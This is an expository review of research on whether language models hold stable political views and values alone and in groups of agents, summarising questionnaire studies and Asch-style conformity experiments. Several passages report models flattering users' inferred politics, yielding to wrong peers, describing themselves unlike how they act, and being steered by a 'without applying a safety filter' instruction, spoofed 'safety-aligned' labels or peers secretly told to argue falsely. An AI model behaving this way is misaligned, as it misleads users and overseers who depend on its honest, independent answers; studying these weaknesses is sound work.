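# Whether language models keep the same views and behaviour alone and in groups, and how other models shift them

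## What a model's profile is and what it means for peers to shift it

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, then train it further so that its continuations read as an assistant's replies. When asked whether a city should close its centre to cars, or whether it is wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings, such a model usually gives an answer that reads as a view. A model's profile is the pattern of political stances, moral judgements and habits of conduct that its replies form over many questions and situations. A stance is a position on one contested question, and researchers often score it from −1 (strongly against) through 0 (neutral) to +1 (strongly for).

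A model's default profile is the views and behaviour it shows when it hasn't been given a persona. Developers shape this profile deliberately, and some publish the character they are aiming for. A researcher can also give the model a persona, with an instruction such as "you are a retired farmer who distrusts the government". If the farmer grows more trusting over ten rounds of a simulated discussion, it can be hard to tell whether the other speakers persuaded him or the model drifted back towards its default.

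### How a group of agents works

An agent is a running copy of a model with its own instructions and history, able to act or take part in a discussion. Two agents can run on the same underlying model and differ only in the text they are given. When several agents talk, each one's output becomes part of the text that the others read before they write. The conversation doesn't change the trained model, so peers influence an agent only through the text it reads, and that influence disappears if the agent is restarted without that text.

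Ni and Zou (2026) used a very simple setup of this kind in *Silent Dissent*. An agent first completes a factual statement alone, for example by naming the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Família. Its answer stays in the transcript, scripted peers all give the same wrong answer (Rome, say, where the agent had written Madrid), and a moderator asks the agent to complete the statement again. With three such peers, the share of agents that switched to the wrong answer was 8% for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for Gemma-4-E4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. All four models have downloadable weights.

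Qwen3.5-4B appears firmer than the other models here, but most of that firmness seems to have come from seeing its own first answer. When Ni and Zou replaced that answer in the transcript with a note saying only that it had submitted one, the model switched to the peers' answer on 89% of questions. The tendency to stay with a visible earlier position is called anchoring, and it complicates nearly every experiment in which agents speak more than once.

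### What "stable" can mean

A model's stance can hold when the same question is repeated, when the task or wording changes, or when its peers change, and it can be stable in one of these ways without the others. Suppose a model scores +0.6 on closing the city centre to cars in all twenty runs. If it is then asked to write a leaflet for shopkeepers who depend on passing drivers, the stance in the leaflet may score −0.2. A second model's scores might range from +0.2 to +1.0 between runs, yet average +0.6 under every wording and with any peers. That average describes the second model well, even though a single answer from it is a poor guide.

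The Llama agents show this split. Ni and Zou had the model always pick the most likely next piece of text, so it would give the same answer if asked again. They also kept only facts that the model got right both as a whole and in their two component steps (which country, which capital). The answers were therefore steady across repeats and, to a modest extent, across related questions. Yet 90% of them changed in a group. We can't assume that figure holds for stances, because a factual question has a right answer that can pull an agent back, and a question like whether to close the city centre to cars has nothing comparable.

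### Softening, hardening, switching and homogenization

A stance softens when it moves towards 0 and hardens when it moves away from 0. It switches side when its sign changes. A group homogenizes when the spread of its members' stances falls. This can happen around any stance, not just near 0, though people often confuse homogenizing with softening.

A group's average view can change even if only one member moves. *Group-Induced Extremization*, a review from the early 1970s by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, gives an example of a four-person group in which only the dissenter moves. The table puts the example's numbers on the −1 to +1 scale and adds a second possible outcome, in which everybody settles on +0.4.

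| | Before | Only D moves | All settle on +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Agent B | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Agent C | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Agent D | −0.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Group mean | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Average distance from neutral | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0 |

When all four settle on +0.4, A has softened, C has hardened, B has not moved, and D has switched sides but is as far from neutral as it began. The spread is gone, and the group's mean has moved away from neutral, but the members' average distance from neutral has fallen. One researcher could therefore correctly report that the discussion hardened the group, and another that it softened the agents. The experiments that Lamm and colleagues reviewed mostly used the group's mean.

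### What the study of human groups supplies

Most experiments with dissenting peers are based on one about judging the length of lines. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, seated a student among others who were secretly working for the experimenter, and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others unanimously named a wrong line. The 123 students tested this way erred on 36.8% of those rounds, while students who judged alone erred on fewer than 1%. Most answers were still correct and 24% of the students never yielded, so Asch resisted the reading that people simply submit. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern and still found errors on 33% of rounds, or 25% when correct answers earned money. On political statements, which have no correct answer, the rate of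 conformity was 38%.

Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, separated two reasons people follow a group that is plainly wrong. Informational influence is accepting what others say as evidence about the world, and normative influence is conforming to what they expect. To tell the two apart, they varied Asch's procedure. Participants who answered face to face made 7.1 errors on average out of a possible 24, while those who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons made 5.9. Promising theatre tickets to the most accurate groups raised the average behind the partitions to 12.5, presumably because each participant now felt bound to the rest. Participants who first wrote their own judgement on a sheet of paper made fewer than two errors in either setting.

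Qwen3.5-4B's visible first answer is the counterpart of the written judgement, although the two may have the same effect for different reasons. Deutsch and Gerard thought that writing an answer down creates an expectation that the writer then wants to live up to. For a language model, the earlier answer may just be text that makes the same answer more likely. It is hard to say whether models undergo anything like normative influence. They have no acquaintances to lose, but training on human writing and human ratings could well have taught them to behave as if they did.

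A related distinction is between compliance, which is changing only what one says, and acceptance, which is changing what one thinks. In *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, Kelman (1953) had schoolchildren hear a message about comic books that went against their views and then write essays on the subject. Children whom he pressed and rewarded to agree conformed most in their essays, but those he left freer changed their attitudes more on a later questionnaire. In his memoir *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) added that compliance tends to show only while the source of the influence can observe it.

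Experimenters therefore compare public answers with private ones. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out that they have usually had one group of people answer publicly and a different group privately, so chance differences between the groups add noise to the comparison. With models, experimenters can easily avoid this problem by restarting the same agent from the same transcript and changing only who will see the reply. They can also examine a model's internal activity. Ni and Zou did this with four models and found that, in three of them, agents that had switched to the peers' answer still clearly represented the unstated step behind their own answer (Spain, in the Madrid example). They call this a retained premise, not a belief.

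Discussion often moves a group of like-minded people towards a more extreme point in the direction they already leaned, which Sunstein (1999) calls group polarization in *The Law of Group Polarization*. In experiments that Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni published in 1969, which Lamm and colleagues summarize, the average attitude to de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18 on a scale from −3 to +3, and the average attitude to Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. Sunstein attributes polarization to social pressure and to a lopsided stock of arguments, because a group that leans one way will mostly hear reasons for leaning further. He notes that groups do not systematically polarize in James Fishkin's deliberative polls, where organizers give a diverse group prepared material on each issue.

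Lamm and colleagues attributed much of the effect to minorities crossing over, as D does in the table. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, proposed a third explanation that doesn't depend on influence from others. They argued that part of the hardening comes from repeatedly stating one's own attitude, and reported two studies in support. Earlier experimenters had ruled out an effect of answering a questionnaire twice, but people repeat themselves more than that in a discussion. The proposal applies directly to agents in a discussion because they restate their position every round. This is the reason for the solo run, in which an agent goes through the same rounds but sees only its own earlier text.

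Personality psychologists have long disputed whether people's conduct follows from their traits or from the situation they are in. Asch's results support both views. Some students never erred while others, in the same room with the same lines, erred on all 12 rounds, which suggests a difference in character. But the situation seems to matter too, because the error rate ranged from 17% on one round to 54% on another, and the rounds that were hard at one college tended to be hard at the other two. To find the trait responsible, Franzen and Mader measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and the five broad dimensions of personality that psychologists commonly use. Only openness was convincingly related to yielding. So people differ in how they respond to group pressure, but standard questionnaires are poor at predicting who will yield.

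In Ni and Zou's results, the rate of yielding varies about as much within one model as it does across models. It ranges from 8% to 90% across models, and from 8% to 89% within Qwen3.5-4B, depending on one line of the transcript. Firmness may therefore not be a fixed trait of the model. Some of the difference between models could also come from the format, because Llama received its text as a chat and the others received a plain transcript.

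### Three readings

There are three broad explanations for why a model's stances look different in a group. On the model reading, the profile comes from training, and other speakers at most mask it temporarily. If so, a model's behaviour alone should predict its behaviour among others, and much of the shift seen in a group should also appear when the model runs alone. On the setting reading, the profile comes from the instructions, the format and the other speakers, so one model should show different profiles in different settings, and different models in the same setting should become more alike. On the artefact reading, much of the measured profile, or of the measured shift, comes from how researchers ask questions and score answers.

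All three can be partly right about one experiment. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took records of 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, in which players decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao then replaced each person with an agent that started from that person's first answer, and counted how often groups ended in full agreement. Among the human groups, 24% did so if members who never spoke are assumed to keep their last recorded answer, and 57% did if only members who posted a message are counted.

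The agents, all running on one DeepSeek model, agreed far more often. In chat mode, 87% of groups ended unanimous, but only 31% did when Shao hid the peers' messages, so most of that agreement depended on seeing those messages. In reasoning mode, where the model reasons at length before answering, 100% of groups ended unanimous with the messages visible and 91% with them hidden. Even without seeing each other's messages, those agents usually reached the same answer, although they had started from different people's answers. An observer who saw only the discussions would have attributed nearly all of this agreement to the peers.

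The scoring rule does not fully explain the gap between agents and people either. In the 45 groups where every human spoke, 51% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85% of the agent groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. The gap for chat mode is therefore 34 points, down from 62 in the cruder comparison of all 100 groups.

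## Questionnaires given to one model alone

To tell whether peers changed a model's views, researchers first need to know how much those views vary when the model is alone. Most of the evidence comes from tests written for people. A researcher gives a model a political questionnaire and scores its answers as if a voter had given them, which places the model on a political scale. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) reports that 24 models mostly scored left of centre on several such tests, and later studies have usually found the same.

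### How answers become a score

The best-known test, the Political Compass, has 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum turns the answers into an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian), each between −10 and +10. The publisher doesn't disclose the weights, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and inferred the weights from the scores. They found that 18 propositions affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic proposition and 0.47 for a social one.

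With this scoring, a model can appear to have political views without reacting to the propositions. If it always picked the first option on the list, it would land 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis. If it answered at random, it would land near the centre on average and look moderate. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested, seems to have answered at random. It scored close to the centre, and only half of its answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction, as chance would give. Even for Gemma 3 27B, which had a clear lean, only about 70% of the answers pointed that way.

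Voting-advice questionnaires compare a respondent with parties or candidates. On the Swiss one, Smartvote, "yes" counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, scored a model's agreement with a party like this:

agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference / 100²)

The squaring makes the measure lenient towards mild disagreement. A model that answered "rather yes" wherever a party's members answered "rather no" would be on the opposite side every time and still score 75.

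In each forced-choice item, the model picks one of two values or actions. Researchers then rank the values by how often the model picks each one.

### Asking again and asking differently

Single answers vary more between runs than overall scores do, because chance variation mostly cancels out in an average. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) had a model recommend a party to each of 6,022 survey respondents twice. The model named the same party 85% of the time, while each party's share of the recommendations hardly changed. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found a similar pattern in personality questionnaires. When models were given an identical item twice, their answers matched exactly in 70.5% of cases. But when the answers to 35 repeated items were averaged for each of 50 models, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.915.

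Repeating a prompt captures only part of the variation, though. Debevc and colleagues split the variance of a score C over many different prompts s into two terms:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The first term is the variation between runs of the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The second is the variation between prompts. Researchers often set a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero so that it always gives its most likely answer. This removes the first term. In the larger models that Debevc and colleagues tested, however, the second term grew as the temperature fell, and the total stayed about the same. Twenty identical answers at temperature zero are therefore very weak evidence that a stance is firm. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) also reports that the wording of the prompt significantly affected every score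 on a second political quiz, while settings such as temperature affected none.

Small changes in wording can change a model's score substantially. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) changed only the opening question of each prompt. Asking how Mistral 7B "perceives" a proposition, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0. Across ten such paraphrases, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions, but both models' scores stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant.

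These are old models, but Debevc and colleagues found the same sensitivity in newer ones, using 300 combinations of wording, language, option order and answer format. The wording effects remained even after they reversed the order of the options and of the answer letters and averaged the results to cancel out any tendency to pick the first option. In conversation, an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" raised the models' social scores by 0.59 to 3.12 points and their agreement with a proposition about racial superiority by 1.32 steps on a four-step scale.

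Translation usually has a smaller effect, typically shifting scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points in the 14 languages that Debevc and colleagues used. Some of this shift may be systematic. *Clash of Languages* (2026) describes a neutral point that moves with the language of the prompt, in a pattern that different models largely share. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tend to side with the country whose language the prompt is in.

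Models differ widely in how much the language of a question changes their answers, and averages can hide this. Barmettler asked models to vote on the same Swiss referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four languages on 98% of the referendums, and Mistral Large did so on 50%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% of the time in Romansh, although it declined to answer 42% of the Romansh questions.

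### Views that appear only when a model has to choose

A more basic objection is that these tests create the views they measure. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the Political Compass test without requiring them to pick an option. Four never gave a usable answer, and the most compliant model gave one about three quarters of the time. In 95 of 100 sampled unusable answers, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Röttger and colleagues argue that we can't draw conclusions about a model from a side it took only because a researcher insisted.

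In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how forcing models to choose affects measurements of their values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends", which the models did in 48% to 100% of comparisons. The researchers then ranked each model's values using only its decisive answers, and compared this ranking with the values it favoured in concrete dilemmas where it had to choose. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.7, up from about 0.2 when it had to choose in both tasks. This suggests that models have some real priorities, and that forcing a choice mixes them with answers that mean very little. When models could abstain in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, partly because so few decisive choices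 remained.

Defenders of the tests can reply that the results recur too reliably to come from the format alone. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's ideology as a relatively stable pattern in the positions it expresses under repeated questioning, which avoids the question of whether it believes them. There is also some direct evidence that forcing models to choose matters less than it seems. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports that adding a neutral option to tests of social bias rarely shifted the measured preferences by more than five percentage points.

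Reproducibility alone doesn't answer the objection, because a model could give the same answer every time it is made to choose without holding a view. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) offers a better reply. It examines which arguments eight models include, put first or develop at length when they write freely on a topic, without being made to choose an answer. All eight came out libertarian-left on all three measures. I think the general direction of the lean therefore survives the objection, though its size and the answers to particular questions often don't.

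Some researchers now keep only the stances that a model gives consistently when asked in several ways. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, showed models 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries, with five multiple-choice prompts and two open-ended ones for each post. They counted the multiple-choice answers as reliable only if at least four agreed and none took the opposite side, and they dropped the post if the open-ended replies conflicted with those answers. This filter is sensible, but it selects for consistency, so the stances that pass it show a model's firmest views and give little information about how firm its views are in general.

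The objection also applies to group experiments. Instructing agents to argue for a position forces a choice too, and if they later soften that position, they may just be drifting back to "it depends".

### Progressive on one instrument, centrist on another

Barmettler mainly wanted to know whether a questionnaire predicts how a model would vote on actual proposals. He gave the Smartvote questionnaire to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. He then gave nine leading models the official text on 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, asked for a yes or a no on each, and compared the answers with the parties' voting recommendations. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the questions in the main version of the referendum test, which left eight models.

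For each model, Barmettler ordered six parties from left to right and correlated that order with the model's agreement with each party. A value of −1 means that agreement falls steadily from left to right, and +1 means that it rises steadily. The average was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums. On the referendums, five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte, a centre party, so the positive average doesn't mean the models were right-wing. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

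These correlations are rough because they rest on only six parties and eight models, and none of the referendum correlations was individually significant. But the change went in the same direction for all eight models. A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict which side it leaned towards on the referendums (correlation −0.25), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

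The reason the position changed is less clear. Barmettler favours the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but grow cautious when a specific bill involves trade-offs. However, the main version of the referendum test gave only a short summary of each proposal, while the Smartvote questions came with arguments for and against, so it isn't obvious that the referendums presented more trade-offs. A general tendency to vote no could also explain the change. Left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that rejects most proposals will look less left-wing whatever the proposals contain. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 referendums and Mistral Large on 40, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, but the other six models voted yes about half the time.

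Another possible explanation is that the models remembered the referendum results. GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote on 98% of the referendums, and it may have read about many of the results in training. Barmettler found no significant drop in matches for votes held after a model's release, but there were few such votes. He argues that remembering results could not explain a shift between parties, but I think it could if the centre parties are usually on the winning side. The two instruments also cover different proposals. The study establishes that "left of centre" describes these models on one test and not on another, which fits both the setting reading and the artefact reading of the profile.

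### What models report and what they choose

Another weakness of questionnaires about character is that they depend on a model's description of itself. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, instead wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, including organization, financial risk-taking and yielding to others. Each scenario offers two sensible options. For organization, the options are to start with a loose arrangement and adapt it, or to set up fixed categories first. Depending on the scenario, the model chooses for itself, gives everyday advice, recommends a strategy for a task, or carries out the task. The model's profile records, for each pattern, how often it chose the option that shows more of that pattern, such as the more organized one.

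To check that the profile was reproducible, Liu and colleagues split the scenarios within each register into two halves and computed a profile from each. The two profiles correlated at 0.933 on average. Profiles of the same model in different registers correlated at 0.76 on average, with a range from 0.37 to 0.97. Measurement noise explains very little of this drop. Liu and colleagues estimate the reliability of the full set of scenarios at 0.963, and correcting for it raises the average only to about 0.79. The profiles for the two kinds of advice had the highest correlation (0.89). The first-person and task profiles correlated at only 0.63, so how a model says it would act is a mediocre guide to how it carries out a task.

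A correlation compares the shape of two profiles and ignores their overall level. To capture the level, Liu and colleagues measured the gap between each pattern's highest and lowest share across the four registers in each model. The average gap was 23.4 percentage points. Each share was based on at most 40 scenarios, so part of that gap is due to chance.

They also gave the models standard questionnaires on the same traits. The self-reported score and the observed share differed by 22.7 points on average, and by at least 40 points in a fifth of cases. The widest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in the scenarios. These gaps are hard to interpret exactly because rescaled questionnaire answers and shares of choices are different units. The models were also all open-weight and from 2024. But Mahajan and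 colleagues saw a related problem across a wider range of models. Adding a model's own ranking of values to its instructions often didn't make its choices in dilemmas match the ranking any better, and it made the Claude models' choices match less well.

### Personas and users

A persona can move a test score across most of the scale. Debevc and colleagues measured an economic score of −2.73 for Gemma 3 12B with no persona, +6.94 when they asked it to play a believer in free markets, and −7.42 when they asked it to play a Marxist. Larger models seem to range more widely under personas. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues gave seven models 200,000 persona descriptions, most of them with no stated politics. The scores covered 14% to 35% of the Political Compass for the smallest models and up to 49% for the largest. In *Auditing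 Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), the framing in a model's standing instructions accounted for far more of the variation in scores than the choice of model did.

Models don't adopt every persona fully. When Debevc and colleagues asked models to play an authoritarian left-winger, most moved left on economics, but on social questions they chose the authoritarian answer only about half the time, the rate expected by chance. A model given a persona like the retired farmer may therefore have adopted only part of it before any discussion starts.

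Users can shift a model's answers without assigning it a persona. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions that divide American parties. With no information about who was asking, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the figure fell to 14–43%. When the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%. The models may have taken the opening partly as an instruction to answer like a Republican. But when Törnberg and Schimmel gave no identity and asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models named the Democratic one 75% of the time. So even a model answering a questionnaire alone may be adapting to a questioner it infers from the prompt.

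The user's choice of words can change which side a model takes on a policy question. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) swapped loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants", while keeping the question the same. The swaps reversed the model's side in 16.9% of paired questions for seven open-weight models and in 4.2% for three closed ones. The researchers call such shifts towards the user's apparent position ideological mimicry.

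In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found that telling models to take a left or right position usually changed their answers to 200 yes/no questions only a little. Showing them a few political questions answered from one side changed their answers much more. When they reversed the questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models moved away from the side the examples favoured, and only Gemma and the GPT-5 models still followed the examples. For the rest, the first result may have reflected the form of the questions more than a change of stance.

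A user who argues back is the closest parallel to a peer. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics, with another model playing the user for five turns on each topic. In one version the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion, and in the other the user only argued. They counted a topic as sycophantic if the assistant ended up on whichever side the user had taken. The median rate was 50% when the user asked and 79% when the user argued. The 79% figure may be somewhat high, because the model that judged the debates looked at whether the assistant conceded arguments, and an assistant can concede an argument without giving up its position.

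A ranking of models by how far they bend to users could be badly wrong about how they behave among peers, though only one comparison is available. *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports on a study of 21 models, done at the State University of Campinas (UNICAMP) in Brazil. Twenty of the models were left of the midpoint when they knew nothing about the user, and all 21 moved towards the user's politics once they knew them. Llama 3.1 8B moved least, but the same model yielded to its peers 90% of the time in Ni and Zou's experiment. The two results don't contradict each other, because the first study was about opinions and the second was about facts.

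## Experiments that confront a model with dissenting peers

Many researchers have adapted Asch's procedure to measure how other agents change a model's answers, which a questionnaire can't show. They first ask a model a question without any peers and record its answer. Then they add a passage in which other agents give a different answer, and ask again. Finally, they repeat the exchange, changing only one feature of the prompt, such as the number of peers.

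In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) ran this design on 23 open-weight models and collected more than a million answers. They used three sets of factual questions: MMLU (multiple choice on school and professional subjects), GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science) and SimpleQA (short facts without answer options). The table shows how often the models switched from a correct answer they had given alone to the peers' wrong one.

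| What the peers did | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four peers, all wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All wrong, and claiming certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All wrong, with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Asking a question twice may itself suggest that the first answer was wrong, and Hussain and Nielbo had no control condition that repeated the question after neutral text. Their evidence that the peers mattered is that 84% to 89% of the new answers matched the one the peers had named. General wavering would have scattered the answers more widely. Lucky guesses also inflate the rates, because a model has little basis for keeping a guess. When the researchers kept only answers that had already survived one wrong peer, four wrong peers still overturned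 14.7% of them on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

### How many peers it takes

In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) varied how many of ten peers disagreed, from none to all ten, in steps of one. They asked yes/no questions about green energy, mandatory vaccination and responsible AI, and ran each combination 30 times. Most of the work used Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a smaller replication on GPT-4o-mini. Both models date from 2024, so the exact thresholds are out of date.

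The models rarely switched when few peers disagreed, switched much more often over a narrow range, and then levelled off. A logistic curve has this S shape:

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(d − t)))

Here d is the share of peers who disagree, t is the share at which the model switches half the time, and k sets how steep the curve is. For opinion questions about green energy where Gemini's earlier answer was "yes", t was about 0.80. If k were 20, a value chosen only for illustration, the chance of a switch would be 1 / (1 + e²), or 12%, with seven of ten peers disagreeing, 50% with eight, and 88% with nine. With one to three dissenters, it would stay below 0.01%.

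Gemini's threshold for switching averaged a little over 70%, while GPT-4o-mini typically switched at 40–50%, often when the dissenters were still a minority. With a threshold of 45% and the same steepness, seven dissenters would make the model switch 99% of the time.

The threshold also depended on the direction of the switch. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert worded each question in five ways, to ask about values, beliefs, attitudes, opinions or intentions. These are Gemini's thresholds for green energy, with the average of the two directions added:

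| Question about | From yes to no | From no to yes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 84.9% | 63.1% | 74.0% |
| Beliefs | 68.9% | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| Attitudes | 62.9% | 92.5% | 77.7% |
| Opinions | 80.1% | 61.9% | 71.0% |
| Intentions | 76.5% | 84.0% | 80.3% |

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert connect the asymmetry to human biases, such as giving more weight to negative information. A simpler explanation is that they assigned the model's "previous" answer instead of asking for it, so some switches may have returned the model to the answer it would have given alone. A model that favours green energy by default would be easier to switch from no to yes than from yes to no. One of the attitude questions asked whether the model's feeling toward green energy was positive because of its financial benefits, and a model might well answer no regardless of its peers' answers.

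If this is right, a default lean should raise one threshold and lower the other, leaving their average roughly unchanged. The averages vary much less than the thresholds, though averages always vary somewhat less than the values they combine.

Current models still follow their peers, but only if they find the peers' answer plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 and 4 releases on ten sentences with a missing word. They first had each model fill each blank 100 times to see which words it used and how often. They then had it choose from a set of words, 100 times alone and 100 times after 1, 2, 5 or 10 other "participants" had all chosen the word it picked less often.

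When the participants chose another word that the model sometimes wrote unprompted, that word's share of the model's answers rose by 22 percentage points with one participant and by 49 with ten. With ten participants, the rise was 30 points for a word the model had never written but that meant nearly the same as its favourite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. Nearly all of the increase came with the first five participants. For words the models already used, the rise with ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

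These results are compatible with the S-curve, because Rajasekaran and Vasileiou varied the size of a unanimous group, while Mehdizadeh and Hilbert varied the level of disagreement within a group of fixed size. The newer experiment also started a fresh chat for every answer, so anchoring to a model's own earlier answers could not reduce its conformity.

### Who the peers are and how they argue

The way a prompt labels a group's members can change how likely a model is to follow the group, even when the labels carry no information. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 open-weight models answered questions from nine tasks after seven peers had given the same wrong answer. With no group labels, the models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time. The researchers then told each model that it belonged to a group defined by an arbitrary colour, by being AI rather than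 human, or by its model family.

Some versions also included an ally, a peer who gave the right answer. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the three kinds of group.

| Who was wrong | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

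Colour labels had the largest effect. When the wrong peers were in Group Green and the model was in Group Blue, the rate at which it followed them fell to 4.2%. The colours were unrelated to accuracy, so the models had not become better at checking answers. Unlike with other outsiders, the models followed a wrong human majority about as often as an unlabelled one.

A correct ally from the majority's own group made almost no difference, whereas a correct dissenter clearly helped in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment. A single ally may have less effect against a larger group, but the tasks and prompts also differed, so the contrast is hard to interpret.

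Labelling the peers as "safety-aligned" raised the rate to 19.6%, and labelling them as not safety-aligned lowered it to 6.2%. Any agent can claim such a label, which could make it easy to manipulate a group of agents. Reasoning step by step before answering reduced the baseline from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group identity.

Assigned status has mixed effects on how often models defer to each other. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that the less capable of two models deferred in 78% of trials, whatever status the researcher gave it. The more capable model deferred in only 37% when it also had the higher status. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in behaviour, with agents in a lower-status role more likely to carry out unsafe requests.

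A claim to authority doesn't reliably add to a peer's influence. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), ten rounds of bare disagreement changed a model's answer in 22.7% of trials, compared with 9.7% when the disagreement came from a physician and 8.3% when it came from a senior physician. Claims of certainty also made peers less persuasive in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment.

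The quality and length of the argument seem to matter more consistently. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent read the opinions of five peers and then give a final answer. Some of the peers had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two such peers, but their accuracy fell sharply once there were three.

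The researchers used model size as a stand-in for expertise and found that Qwen2.5 14B misled other agents more than Qwen2.5 7B did. Lengthening a single wrong argument from one sentence to three paragraphs also lowered accuracy on most tasks. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points on questions where the text supplied the answer. Longer arguments usually also contain more reasons, so this doesn't show that length alone persuades. These models, too, are mostly from 2024.

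### Which model is listening

In most of these experiments the researcher writes the peers' lines, which makes it hard to tell whether a model switches because the peer is persuasive or because the model is easily swayed. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by having seven open-weight models respond to each other's real answers. The models judged whether a text was sarcastic, whether its sentiment was positive, and whether the answer to a commonsense question was yes. Each model first gave an answer and an explanation. When two models disagreed, one read the other's answer and explanation next to its own and decided again. The models then swapped roles.

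The researchers ran each round ten times and measured the change in probability:

shift = P(peer's answer, after reading the peer) − P(peer's answer, alone)

If a model calls a text literal in one run out of ten when alone, and in seven out of ten after a peer has called it literal, the shift is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The researchers averaged the positive shifts over texts to get the influence score, and counted negative shifts separately as backfiring.

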